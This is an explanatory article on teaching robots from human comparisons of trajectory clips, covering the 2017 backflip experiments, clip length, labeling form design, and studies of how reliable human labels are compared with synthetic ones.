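# Learning robot behavior from human preference comparisons over trajectories

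## What learning from trajectory comparisons is and when to use it

Learning from trajectory comparisons teaches a robot a task without anyone having to code what counts as doing it well. A person watches two short recordings of the robot and picks the better one. A program uses hundreds of these choices to fit a function that scores behavior, and the robot then practices until its own behavior scores high. Researchers call this preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), often interchangeably. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses RLHF as the broader term, which also covers ratings, corrections and natural language.

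Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. The Hopper, a simulated two-dimensional robot, can illustrate the terms. It has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, connected by three hinges. At every time step, the control program receives eleven numbers that describe the *state*: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities (Farama Foundation, *Hopper* documentation). The program then outputs an *action*, which consists of three torques, one per hinge. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, here a neural network. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A *reward* is a number that scores a single step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

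At each step, the Hopper's standard reward is one point for staying upright, plus the robot's forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. Maximizing the total trains the robot to hop to the right. A backflip is impossible under the default settings because the run ends as soon as the torso tilts more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Training a robot to do one therefore requires another way to specify the goal.

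### The training loop

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected human feedback as comparisons between trajectory segments. Their system runs three processes at the same time.

The method runs three processes at once. In the first, the policy acts in the simulation, produces trajectories and improves through an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, except that its rewards come from a *reward model*, a second neural network that takes an observation and an action and returns a score. The second process cuts pairs of clips (1.5 seconds per clip in the robotics tasks) out of the trajectories and sends them to a *labeler*, the person who compares them. The labeler picks the left clip or the right one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". The system discards the "can't tell" answers and stores the rest. The third process refits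 the reward model to all the stored answers, assuming that the higher a clip's total score is relative to the other's, the more likely a person is to pick it. The policy then trains on the refitted model's slightly different scores.

The robot sends trajectories to the person, the person's choices go to the reward model, and the reward model sends updated scores back to the robot. These steps run in parallel. The robot keeps practicing on the current reward model while the person decides, because it needs far more practice than anyone could watch. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. Nine hundred pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes of video, or about one percent of that experience. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gives a lower figure, saying that a person has to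 review around 0.1 percent of the robot's behavior.

People have to keep comparing clips for as long as the policy keeps changing. A reward model fitted only to clips of an untrained policy has no examples of what the robot does once it starts to leave the ground, and it may give high scores to odd behavior. Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their robotics comparisons from an untrained policy and collected the rest during training, at a falling rate. When they gathered every comparison at the start instead, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, so the same volley went on indefinitely.

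### What the 2017 experiments found

In their main test, Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robotics tasks with known rewards, including the Hopper, a four-legged "Ant" and a pendulum on a cart. They hid the reward from the robot, which learned only from comparisons. They also removed the rule that ends a run when the robot falls, because it would give the robot information about the goal. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

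To measure the effect of human error, they repeated the training with a *synthetic labeler*, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. But on the Ant, human answers were clearly better, apparently because labelers were told to prefer clips where the robot stands upright, which is a useful hint for a robot that can't walk yet.

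These results are good, but the goals were easy to state, and the instructions stated them. For one robot, the labelers read that it "should move to the right as fast as possible". Each result from human comparisons also comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the labeling on two of the eight tasks. The experiment shows that comparisons can teach a robot a known, simple goal with little human effort. It does not test the method on goals that have no formula, which are the ones people would want it for.

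In the backflip experiment, one of the researchers answered about 900 comparisons in under an hour, and the Hopper learned to flip backward, land upright and repeat the flip. The task had no true reward to measure the result against, so the evidence is the video.

OpenAI's researchers also wrote a backflip reward by hand, which took them two hours. It reads:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backslide)

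Backroll is the speed at which the torso rotates backward, height is the height of the torso, effort is the sum of torque times hinge speed over the three hinges, and backslide is the robot's backward speed. A Hopper trained on this formula does flip, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant". This may be because the formula rewards spinning, especially high up and with a lot of effort, but has no term for the landing. A person who compares clips will mark down an ugly landing even if they hadn't thought about landings beforehand.

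This is weak evidence because it covers one behavior, with one attempt by each approach, and the method's inventors judged which result was more elegant. The hour of labeling also excludes the work of building the labeling system. Still, the example fairly represents the kind of task where comparisons help, one that is easy to judge by eye but hard to specify.

### Where the method came from

Kaufmann and colleagues trace learning from trajectory comparisons to two groups who arrived at it independently in 2011. One group, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, described a training loop in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). The robot shows a candidate policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, a program estimates from the rankings how good any policy is, and the robot uses the estimate to build new candidates. They tried it on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. Their follow-up,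 *APRIL* (2012), added a method for choosing which behavior to show next. Swarm robots were the motivating case because an expert can hardly write a reward for a swarm or demonstrate what each member should do, but can still say which of two swarms did better. The group later tried the approach on a physical robot, the small wheeled e-puck, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*.

The use of short clips comes from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, in which an expert compares short runs of two policies from the same starting state. In the experiments, however, the expert's answers were simulated using the same statistical model that the learner assumed.

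The main change in 2017 was scale. Akrour's group had worked on small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom in the continuous ones, and had assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features chosen by a programmer. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network to learn the features and controlled bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom. This took about a hundred times more comparisons but less than ten times more human time, because people judged clips of a second or two instead of whole trajectories.

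### Comparisons or some other kind of teaching

If a program can measure the goal, a hand-written reward is the better choice. For a robot arm that has to bring its tip to a target, the distance to the target measures nearly everything that matters, and a program can compute it at every step without human input and get the same answer each time. A program can measure forward hopping too. The eight robotics tasks of 2017 were useful tests because they could be solved without comparisons.

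A reward function causes trouble when what it measures differs from what the designer wants. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. The survey also discusses conflicting goals, such as speed and smoothness, which a designer has to weight against each other without knowing the right weights. A labeler who compares trajectories doesn't have to state the weights, because they are implicit in the labeler's choices.

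Labelers can only judge what the video shows. The standard versions of the 2017 tasks penalize large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because viewers can't see torque. Someone who cares about energy use or motor wear would have to measure torque and add the penalty back by hand.

*Demonstrations* are the main alternative to comparisons on real robots. A person steers the robot through the task, and the policy learns to imitate. Kaufmann and colleagues list three weaknesses: somebody has to be able to perform the task well, the robot struggles to outperform its teacher, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. No one can demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged body, for example. But demonstrations provide much more information, since each one supplies an action for every moment of the task. A choice between two clips carries about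 one bit, so the backflip was learned from some 900 bits, roughly a line and a half of typed text. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* considers this the central drawback of comparisons, because although each one is easy to give, the robot may need so many rounds that ordinary users would find the process impractical.

Preference comparisons are also limited because a labeler can only choose among things the robot already does. In simulation, the Hopper can move randomly for hours until it does something like a flip, but a real arm moving randomly will not fold a shirt. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) trained a real two-armed robot to fold clothes the way a particular user likes. They had people demonstrate the preferred fold because they considered the subtleties of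 folding hard to put into words. Their training still used a comparison, contrasting 60 demonstrations of the wanted fold with 60 of an unwanted one, and this worked better than imitating the wanted fold alone.

*Numerical ratings* contain more information than comparisons if people can give them reliably. Christiano and colleagues found that people had much more trouble giving consistent scores than consistent choices, but they say this from experience and report no measurements. In a related experiment, a program supplied either comparisons or the exact true score of each clip. Comparisons still worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the scores were hard to predict. Neither had a consistent advantage on video games.

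Ratings look more attractive when one trained judge applies a fixed scale. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) taught a real robot arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes. After the arm learned to peel from 50–200 demonstrated strokes, a single expert rated the thickness of the peel in every half-second of the recordings and gave each stroke an overall score. Refining the policy on those ratings improved performance by up to 40 percent, though the size of the gain is uncertain because each condition had only five trials. Thickness changes along a stroke, so a single comparison of two strokes would not have shown where each went wrong.

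*Corrections* come from a person who watches the robot live and takes over when it is about to err. They can prevent a mistake, such as a knife slipping, whereas comparisons are made afterward. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behavior, describes HIL-SERL, a system in which takeovers and demonstrations together brought precise manipulation tasks to near-perfect success within a few hours. This requires a skilled operator's full attention for the whole session. Labelers who compare trajectories can work later, from recordings, and don't need to know how to control the robot. The two methods can also be combined. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) turns each correction into comparisons between what the robot did before and after the person stepped in, without assuming that the correction was perfect.

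### Use on real robots in 2025 and 2026

Comparisons suit exoskeletons, motorized frames that help a person walk or lift, unusually well. The wearer can feel the difference between two settings without watching a clip, no formula defines comfort, and there are only a handful of numbers to tune. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), walkers expressed their preferred assistance over 12 comparisons. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds and reached the wearer's preference with 90.7 percent validation accuracy. Wearers used about 15 percent less energy than in unassisted walking, but that figure combines the benefit of the tuning with the benefit of having a motor at all. Even with exoskeletons, comparisons are not always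 used alone. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), nine adults who tried ankle or elbow devices gave ratings as well as choices. When someone chose the setting they had rated lower, they repeated both answers until the two agreed.

Simply asking people which of two clips is better taught the Hopper to flip, but this does not carry over to robot-arm tasks with many steps and several ways to go wrong. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a real arm on setting a table, folding shorts, plating a piece of toast and putting a cube into a chosen bowl. People compared videos of whole attempts, 239 to 325 pairs per task. When they gave one overall verdict per pair, the arm went on to succeed 33 percent of the time on average, barely above the 31 percent it reached by imitation alone. Collecting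 several times as many verdicts raised this only to 34 percent. When people instead judged each pair on several named criteria, such as speed, hygiene and quality of plating, success rose to 75 percent. Overall verdicts are hard to give when, for example, one attempt at the toast uses the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People have no good way to say which is better, and the reward model learns from their noisy answers. Each method had only 20 test runs per task, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

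Some groups now use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input, to make the comparisons instead of people. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one to train a two-armed Mobile ALOHA robot on three tasks, entirely on the real robot. People also use comparisons to evaluate policies that are already trained. Wan and colleagues describe RoboArena, where evaluators watch two policies attempt a task without knowing which is which, and their choices are combined into a ranking.

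## What to show people and what to ask them

### How much of a run to show

Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a question. In the robotics tasks, the team also tried single frames, with a program supplying the answers, and concluded that matching the results from clips would have taken far more comparisons. A longer clip was more useful for training the reward model than a shorter one, but less useful per frame.

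The choice of clip length therefore depends on how long people take to judge clips of different lengths. Labelers needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so trimming it further saved little. Past a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which this was true. A longer clip takes time that labelers could spend on another pair, while a shorter one gives them less to judge for almost the same effort. A team with a different robot can find its own value by timing a few labelers on clips of several lengths, although the 2017 figure is still in use. *CLARIFY* (2025) used 1.5-second clips for tasks such as a robot arm turning a dial.

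*SP3O* (2026) derives a related trade-off mathematically. If a labeler can watch N time steps of video between policy updates, clips of L steps give N/(2L) pairs. For example, 6,000 steps make 60 pairs of 50-step clips but only 10 pairs of 300-step clips, and fewer pairs mean a noisier estimate of how good the policy is. But very short clips introduce another error, because the labeler has to guess what the last state will lead to without fully understanding the robot or its surroundings. With one-step clips, judging more pairs doesn't reduce this error. Longer clips reduce it because they show more of the consequences. The best length depends on the relative size of the two errors, so the analysis doesn't give a specific number of seconds.

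For long manipulation tasks, clips of one or two seconds are probably too short. In that time, an arm setting a table may only reach for a plate. If the other clip shows it lowering a cup, the labeler is comparing two different jobs. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) calls this stage misalignment. In its experiment, people compared pairs of 20-step clips of a skilled simulated arm opening a window, and tended to prefer whichever clip came later in the task. From such answers, the reward model learns that pulling the handle is better than reaching for it, which doesn't help the robot decide how to reach. If the preference for late stages is strong enough, the number of extra comparisons needed can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the number of stages. *STAIR* keeps the clips short and pairs those from similar stages, measuring similarity by how readily the current policy gets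 from one state to the other.

Torne and colleagues show whole attempts instead, so both videos start at the beginning of the task and the labeler can see how each attempt ends. The drawback is that one answer covers a minute or so of behavior, and the reward model has to infer which moments led to it. When the team fitted a reward model to overall judgments of table setting, its score jumped near the end of a sample run, at a point where the robot had not completed any major step.

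### Where the two clips start

A Hopper that is already upright when its clip begins will look better than one that starts on the ground, whatever either does next. Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by starting both clips from the same state. Christiano and colleagues could not assume that a robot can be reset to any state, so their clips generally started in different ones. They asked people comparing video game clips to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the player had got into its situation. The method still worked, but the starting positions presumably influenced some of the answers.

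Matching the conditions of two runs is easy in simulation. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had people compare simulated off-road vehicle runs that shared the same start, goal and obstacles. Matching takes more work on a real robot, because nobody can put a half-folded shirt back exactly as it was.

Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026), in *CHOP*, avoided this problem for navigation. They drew four paths on single images from a robot's camera: the path the robot had taken, two copies rotated to either side, and a longer or shorter path, usually toward the side the labeler favored. Four paths make six pairs, so 187,920 scenes produced 1.1 million comparisons. They then retrained three navigation programs and tested them on a four-legged robot among pedestrians, desks and pillars. Programs trained to imitate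 the recorded paths reached the goal in 20 percent of 45 runs. Success rose to 49 percent with training on the paths people preferred in the same images, and to 56 percent with training on a reward model fitted to the comparisons.

Changing only the labels produced a large gain, although each combination of program, training method and setting had just five runs. The technique suits decisions about where to go, but a drawn path can't show jerky motion, and the labeler has to imagine whether the pedestrian will step aside.

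### Camera, playback and instructions

The camera view limits what a labeler can judge. In one of the 2017 tasks, a cart balancing a pendulum could roll off the side of the screen, so the instructions warned contractors to expect many "can't tell" answers. A fixed camera that covers the whole workspace prevents this, but it may miss a gripper slipping. Torne and colleagues' robot records from its wrist as well as from the side, and a labeler can use both views.

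When speed is one of the things people are judging, both videos should run at real speed with the pauses left in. It also helps to shuffle which policy appears on which side. Nayak and colleagues did this when they had three people compare finished policies, and they labeled the policies with neutral letters so that nobody knew which was which.

Contractors in 2017 were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to "only decide on events you actually witness". They also got brief rules for each robot. For the Hopper, moving right came first, and height only broke ties. For an arm reaching toward a dot, staying near the dot for a while and then moving far away was worse than keeping a middling distance throughout. This rule matters because a reward model adds up scores over the clip, and labelers who combine good and bad moments in different ways will give it conflicting answers.

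Small differences in wording can change what people judge. Luan and colleagues asked which clip was more beneficial for achieving the task objective, which may have encouraged people to choose the clip that ended closer to completing the task. Asking in which clip "better things happen" directs attention to the clip itself. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments that vary what labelers know, how they are trained and what the question asks.

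Instructions also need to cover runs that end partway through a clip. In one of that work's experiments, 72 of 500 pairs had one clip cut short because the agent reached an end state. Earlier research on the same task found such clips essential for learning the reward. Christiano and colleagues told people comparing video game clips to count a visible death as definitely bad, but to treat a clip that began after the death as average play.

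### What each answer does to the data

Most forms offer more than "left" and "right", and teams treat the extra answers differently.

| Answer | What the program stores | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right is better | Full weight on the chosen clip | Raises its total score relative to the other |
| Equal | Half the weight on each clip (Christiano and colleagues), or nothing (Torne and colleagues; Seneviratne and colleagues) | Pulls the two totals together, or none |
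| Can't tell | Nothing | None |
| Both bad | Nothing (Seneviratne and colleagues) | None |

"Equal" and "can't tell" mean different things, though they may feel similar to a labeler. A labeler who calls two clips equal has understood both, and the reward model fits that answer best by giving them the same total reward. This is useful when the clips differ in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the color of a mug. Christiano and colleagues considered ties informative as long as they weren't too common. Dropping ties is simpler, but the model then gets no direct evidence about which differences to ignore.

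"Both bad" is a useful option because a comparison only ranks the two attempts. If one robot drops a plate and the other drops two, an honest labeler picks the first, and the model raises the first attempt's score relative to the second's but can't learn from that pair that both were unacceptable. Discarding pairs marked "both bad" doesn't teach it this either, so a team that wants to know how often the robot fails has to count the "both bad" answers separately.

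### Letting labelers name what they are judging

Suppose a robot sets a table twice, once quickly but rattling the plates, and once slowly and carefully. If half the labelers say the quick attempt is better overall and half say the careful one is, the reward model fits their answers best by scoring both attempts equally. It then learns nothing about speed or care, even though the labelers may all have agreed on which attempt was faster and which was gentler.

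In Freeform Preference Learning, the method of Torne and colleagues, labelers compare two attempts on each criterion separately, choosing one or marking them as equivalent. The labelers wrote the criteria themselves for plating toast, while the researchers supplied a list for folding shorts, setting a table and putting a cube into a bowl.

A single reward model handles all the criteria. It is a vision-language model that receives the camera images together with a question such as "What is the score for speed?" Because it reads the criterion as text, it can treat "fast" and "speed" as related instead of learning each from scratch. The probability that a labeler prefers attempt A to attempt B on criterion c is

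P(A preferred to B on c) = σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c))

where r(A, c) is the model's score for attempt A on that criterion, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The score r is a sum over moments in the attempt, and the model computes each term from everything the cameras have recorded up to then. It can therefore take into account that the robot has already put down the plate.

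The policy learns from these scores without merging them into one number. The program scores every recorded attempt on each criterion and rescales the scores so that zero is average. It then adds these scores to the robot's instruction, for example "fold the shorts" followed by "Fast: 1.2", and trains the policy to reproduce the attempt that received them. Poor attempts stay in the training data, marked with low scores. An operator enters high scores to get good behavior and can change the priorities without retraining, but somebody has to find values that the robot can achieve.

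Torne and colleagues tested the method on the four real-robot tasks and two simulated ones. In one simulation, the arm had to put bread and then a can into the right boxes without dropping them. In the other, it had to place a nut quickly on the right-hand peg, although the recorded data contained fast placements only on the left-hand peg. The alternatives were:

- imitating all the demonstrations;
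- imitating the demonstrations plus successful attempts by the robot;
- learning from success, failure and time taken (simulation only);
- using the same multi-criterion reward model but averaging its scores (simulation only);
- learning from overall verdicts, with either the same number of video pairs or, as far as the labeling budget allowed, the same number of judgments.

The method averaged 75 percent on the real robot, 38 percentage points above the runner-up, which was imitation with the robot's own successes added. Using people's overall verdicts did slightly worse than the runner-up, even though the policy used both kinds of feedback in the same way, so the method's advantage on real robots seems to come from asking people better questions.

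The simulation results are less clear-cut. On the bread-and-can task, the method succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for overall verdicts, a difference within the margin of error. Averaging the multi-criterion scores and training the policy more conventionally gave only 18 percent, so how the policy used the scores mattered much more on this task than how many criteria people judged. Separate criteria did better on the peg task, where the robot placed the nut in about 253 time steps, compared with 392 for overall verdicts. It did this by combining the speed of the left-peg recordings with the location of the slow ones.

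Torne and colleagues found that labelers gave each answer about 1.85 times as fast when they judged several criteria together, because they watched the videos only once. At that rate, judging a pair on five criteria would take about 2.7 times as long as giving a single verdict, but it would yield five answers. On the toast task, labelers used 41 different labels, which fell into six topics. As the robot improved at folding shorts, they went from judging whether each fold happened at all to judging wrinkles and alignment. A fixed questionnaire written at the start would probably have missed some of this.

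### Asking for reasons

A labeler can also give a reason for their choice, which could keep the reward model from learning the wrong feature. If the better clip always shows a large red box and the worse one a small blue box, the model can fit every answer using color alone. The reason "because the box is larger" rules that out, provided that the model uses it properly.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, train a reward model using the reasons people give for their choices. A language model turns each reason into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward model also turns each trajectory into a vector, then splits it into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder. They train the reward model so that the part aligned with the reason accounts for the choice. In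 the stricter of two versions, the remainder must also add the same amount to both trajectories' scores.

The test used simulated arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always had the same color within a task, and in the test the colors were swapped. A model trained without reasons, on camera images of the picking-up task alone, chose correctly in 17 percent of swapped pairs, far worse than guessing, because it had learned the color. Training on four tasks, in which the larger cube was sometimes red and sometimes blue, raised this to 53 percent. Having the model also score trajectories against the reason, without splitting the vector, gave 81 percent, and the full method reached 96 percent. In another test, where the irrelevant feature was the background color, reasons raised accuracy from 37 to 79 percent on a pushing task and from 23 to 90 percent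 on a version with a wall in the way.

People may not need to explain every choice. In a version of the cube test without camera images, the reward model reached 78 percent accuracy after the color swap when a quarter of the pairs came with reasons, and 82 percent when all of them did. But a program generated both the choices and the reasons in these experiments, and in the cube tests the reason was always correct. The experiments show that good reasons can keep a reward model from relying on irrelevant features. Hwang and colleagues did not test people's reasons, which may be vague, incomplete or made up after the fact.

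Nayak and colleagues did use human reasons. For 350 pairs of vehicle runs, a person chose the better run and ticked tags such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model had to predict the tags as well as the choice. The resulting reward, added to an ordinary task reward, gave the following results at the higher of two weights:

| Training of the reward model | Runs that reached the goal safely | Preference rate in blind comparisons |
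|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 68% | 67% |
| Choices and regularization | 82% | 82% |
| Choices, reasons and regularization | 73% | 80% |

Regularization here penalizes scores that are very large or change abruptly from one moment to the next. It requires no extra work from the labeler, and it did at least as well as the tags. At the lower weight, combining tags with regularization had the highest success rate, 78 percent compared with 75 percent for regularization alone. Such differences are hard to interpret with three judges and a small set of test scenes. Tags did better than choices alone, but a team should try regularization before asking people for more work. The experiment also had no equivalent of the color swap, where reasons helped most clearly.

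### Replacing the second clip with a sentence

In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) show the labeler only one trajectory and ask how it should change. The labeler might type "move farther from the stove". The program adds the vector for this sentence to the vector for the trajectory to get an imaginary improved version, then records that the labeler prefers this version to the original. It also assumes that the labeler mentioned what mattered most, so the imaginary version should be better than those that other sentences would have produced.

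Ten people tried both methods with a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. They answered 20 questions of each type. Their survey ratings were 23.9 percent higher on average for the language method, and they spent 11.3 percent less time per question, including typing, because they watched only one video. They also gave higher ratings to the trajectories the language method selected. However, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient.

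Those figures don't include the setup work. Before anyone could use the approach, the researchers had to train the program to connect sentences with movements, using 321 trajectories and 496 sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. A user who cares about something else, such as noise, may type a clear sentence that the program can't use. Ordinary comparisons don't have this limitation, since people can choose for reasons that nobody anticipated.

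### Getting comparisons from corrections

When someone takes over from a robot, a program can turn that judgment into comparisons without asking the person any questions. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* does this in two ways. It assumes that the person's path is better than what the robot was about to do, and compares the two at 30 matching points. It also assumes that the robot's behavior got steadily worse before the person stepped in, so it treats each moment leading up to the takeover as better than the next.

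The data came from 120 people who supervised a real robot arm during pick-and-place tasks and made 876 usable corrections. Comparisons based on the corrected path were better for inferring where the person wanted the object. Comparing point by point worked much better than comparing whole paths. The moments before the takeover were more useful for predicting when a person would intervene, with an average error of about a second. Using both did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data.

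These results show that the timing of a correction contains information, but the experiment did not train a robot on it. The assumption of steady decline is also a simplification. A person may step in late because they were distracted, or early because they expected trouble that the robot would have avoided.

### A comparison form for putting away glasses

The form below is an invented example for a robot arm that moves three wet glasses from a dish rack to a cupboard shelf. The task has several stages and conflicting goals, so people compare whole attempts on separate criteria.

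The labeler sees two complete attempts side by side, in random order and at real speed, with a replay button. Each attempt has a view of the whole counter and a view from the robot's wrist. Tape marks on the rack keep the starting positions the same.

**Instructions.** "The robot should put all three glasses upright on the middle shelf without knocking them against anything. Judge only what you can see. If a glass breaks, that attempt is worse on handling, no matter how well the rest went."

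**Questions.** For each one, choose *left*, *right*, *equal* or *can't tell*.

1. Which attempt left the glasses better placed?
2. Which attempt handled the glasses more gently?
3. Which attempt was faster?
4. Is there anything else that matters here? Name it and choose.

**Optional.** "What did you see that decided question 2?" and a box to tick if both attempts were unacceptable.

Suppose the left-hand robot finishes in 40 seconds but clinks two glasses together, and the right-hand robot takes 70 seconds and makes no sound. Both leave the glasses in good order. The labeler answers "equal" on placement, "right" on handling and "left" on speed, and gives "two glasses touched" as the reason for the handling answer. Under question 4, the labeler writes "water on the counter" but answers "can't tell" because the arm blocks the view in one video.

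The program stores three comparisons from this pair. It splits the weight equally between the two attempts for placement, and puts all the weight on the right-hand attempt for handling and on the left-hand attempt for speed. It stores the reason with the handling comparison. It stores no comparison for the water but keeps the label, and if other labelers mention the same thing, the team should move the camera.

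## How well people judge short clips

People will misjudge some pairs of clips, and there is usually no answer key. Researchers therefore estimate label quality indirectly. They compare people's choices with synthetic labels computed from the reward function, compare different people's choices with one another, or show one person the same pair twice to see whether the answer changes.

### Three measures, none of which is accuracy

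Checking people's answers against a known reward seems the closest thing to marking them right or wrong. By this standard, people comparing video game clips in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their answers. These mistakes did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites an earlier study with higher error rates, from 12 to 37 percent.

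Calling people's answers errors when they disagree with the reward assumes that the reward is right. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that people and a scripted program often disagreed on every task. It attributes the disagreement to flaws in the program and warns that tests with scripted answers can mislead. Tasks like the backflip have no known reward to check answers against.

Measuring agreement between people doesn't require a formula, but people can make the same mistake. If the camera hides a glass hitting the shelf, fifty viewers may agree that nothing happened. Two people can also disagree without either being mistaken, because they may want different things from a robot. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a test of how well robots adapt to individual users, therefore has participants answer more than once. If someone's answers are stable but differ from other people's, the difference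 probably reflects taste.

Researchers measure a person's consistency by repeating some pairs. *FARPLS* (2024), for example, included ten such check pairs in a session of 115 robot pick-and-place comparisons. If a labeler choosing between left and right makes random mistakes with probability e, the two answers to a repeated pair match with probability (1 − e)² + e², because the labeler is either right both times or wrong both times. With a 10 percent error rate, 82 percent of the repeats match, and with a 20 percent error rate, 68 percent do. The formula covers only random mistakes. Repeated pairs can't reveal a consistent mistake, such as always picking the faster arm even when it breaks glasses, because the labeler gives the same answer both times.

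### People against a program over ten rounds

The main controlled comparison of human and synthetic labels is Apple's *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia et al., 2024). The researchers trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, and collected labels in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000 of training. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, choosing one clip, a tie or "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs where "cannot tell" won and used 100 of the rest to train the reward model. In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

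Other policies learned from a synthetic labeler. After the tenth round, all the policies trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels.

The table gives normalized returns, averaged over ten runs. A normalized return is the true reward a policy earned, divided by what a policy trained directly on the true reward earned at the same stage. A score of 1 means training on the labels worked as well as training on the true reward.

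| Task | Labels from | After round one only | Up to step 190,000 | Steps 190,000 to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | People | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Stand | Program | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Walk | People | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Walk | Program | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Run | People | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Run | Program | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The first round gives the cleanest comparison between people and the program because the walker had not yet learned anything about its task, so both judged the same pairs of clips. After 20,000 steps of training on those answers alone, the policies trained on people's answers scored higher on all three tasks than those trained on the program's. The lead on running was small, and a score near 1 doesn't mean that the walker could run, because the policy trained on the true reward had presumably learned little by then too.

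Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early lead to ties. When two robots both flail, one still earns slightly more reward, and the program always labeled that one better. People labeled many of these pairs equal, which trains the reward model to ignore the difference. This explanation is plausible, and having the program label close pairs as ties would be an easy way to test it, but the experiment didn't include that test.

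Over the rest of the labeling period, the two sources were about equally good. The gap in the program's favor opened after the last round and was widest on standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people guide a policy less well once its behavior is close to the target. That may be right, but labeling had ended before the gap opened, so the gap also depends on how well two fixed reward models scored behavior that was not in any of their training comparisons. The two groups of policies had also been producing different clips since the second round, so people and the program were judging different material. Further rounds of labeling might have closed the gap.

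The other measures of quality did not track these results. In the first round, the majority's answer matched the program's on 75 percent of pairs for walking, 71 percent for standing and 58 percent for running. Running had the lowest match but the smallest difference in performance. (Every human tie counted as a mismatch, since the program never called one.)

People agreed with each other least when their answers were most useful compared with the program's. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when a group agrees no more than chance would predict and 1 when everyone always agrees. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. A likely reason is that later pairs more often contained one clip that was visibly better. People can easily agree on such a pair, but their answer may not help a walker that already does most things right.

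Metcalf and colleagues tested the effect of keeping only the pairs that people agree on, by training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement in the first round. The walker scored 0.55 on standing and 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for 100 random pairs. On running, the high-agreement pairs did slightly better, 1.08 against 1.01. The 100 pairs with the lowest agreement did worst on every task. Disputed answers are therefore less useful on average, but discarding them also removes the close calls and ties, which may have given people their early advantage. The test was fairly blunt because only 173 usable pairs were available, and 27 of them were in both the high and the low group.

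These results come from one simulated body and an unusually large number of people per pair. If each of 50 people made independent mistakes on 20 percent of pairs, the majority would almost never be wrong. The majority's mistakes are therefore ones that people share, whereas a project with one labeler per pair gets individual mistakes too. The program also had an advantage because its answers came from the same formula that scored the policies. Nobody could judge the same pair twice, so the study could not measure how consistent each person was.

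### When human labels beat synthetic ones

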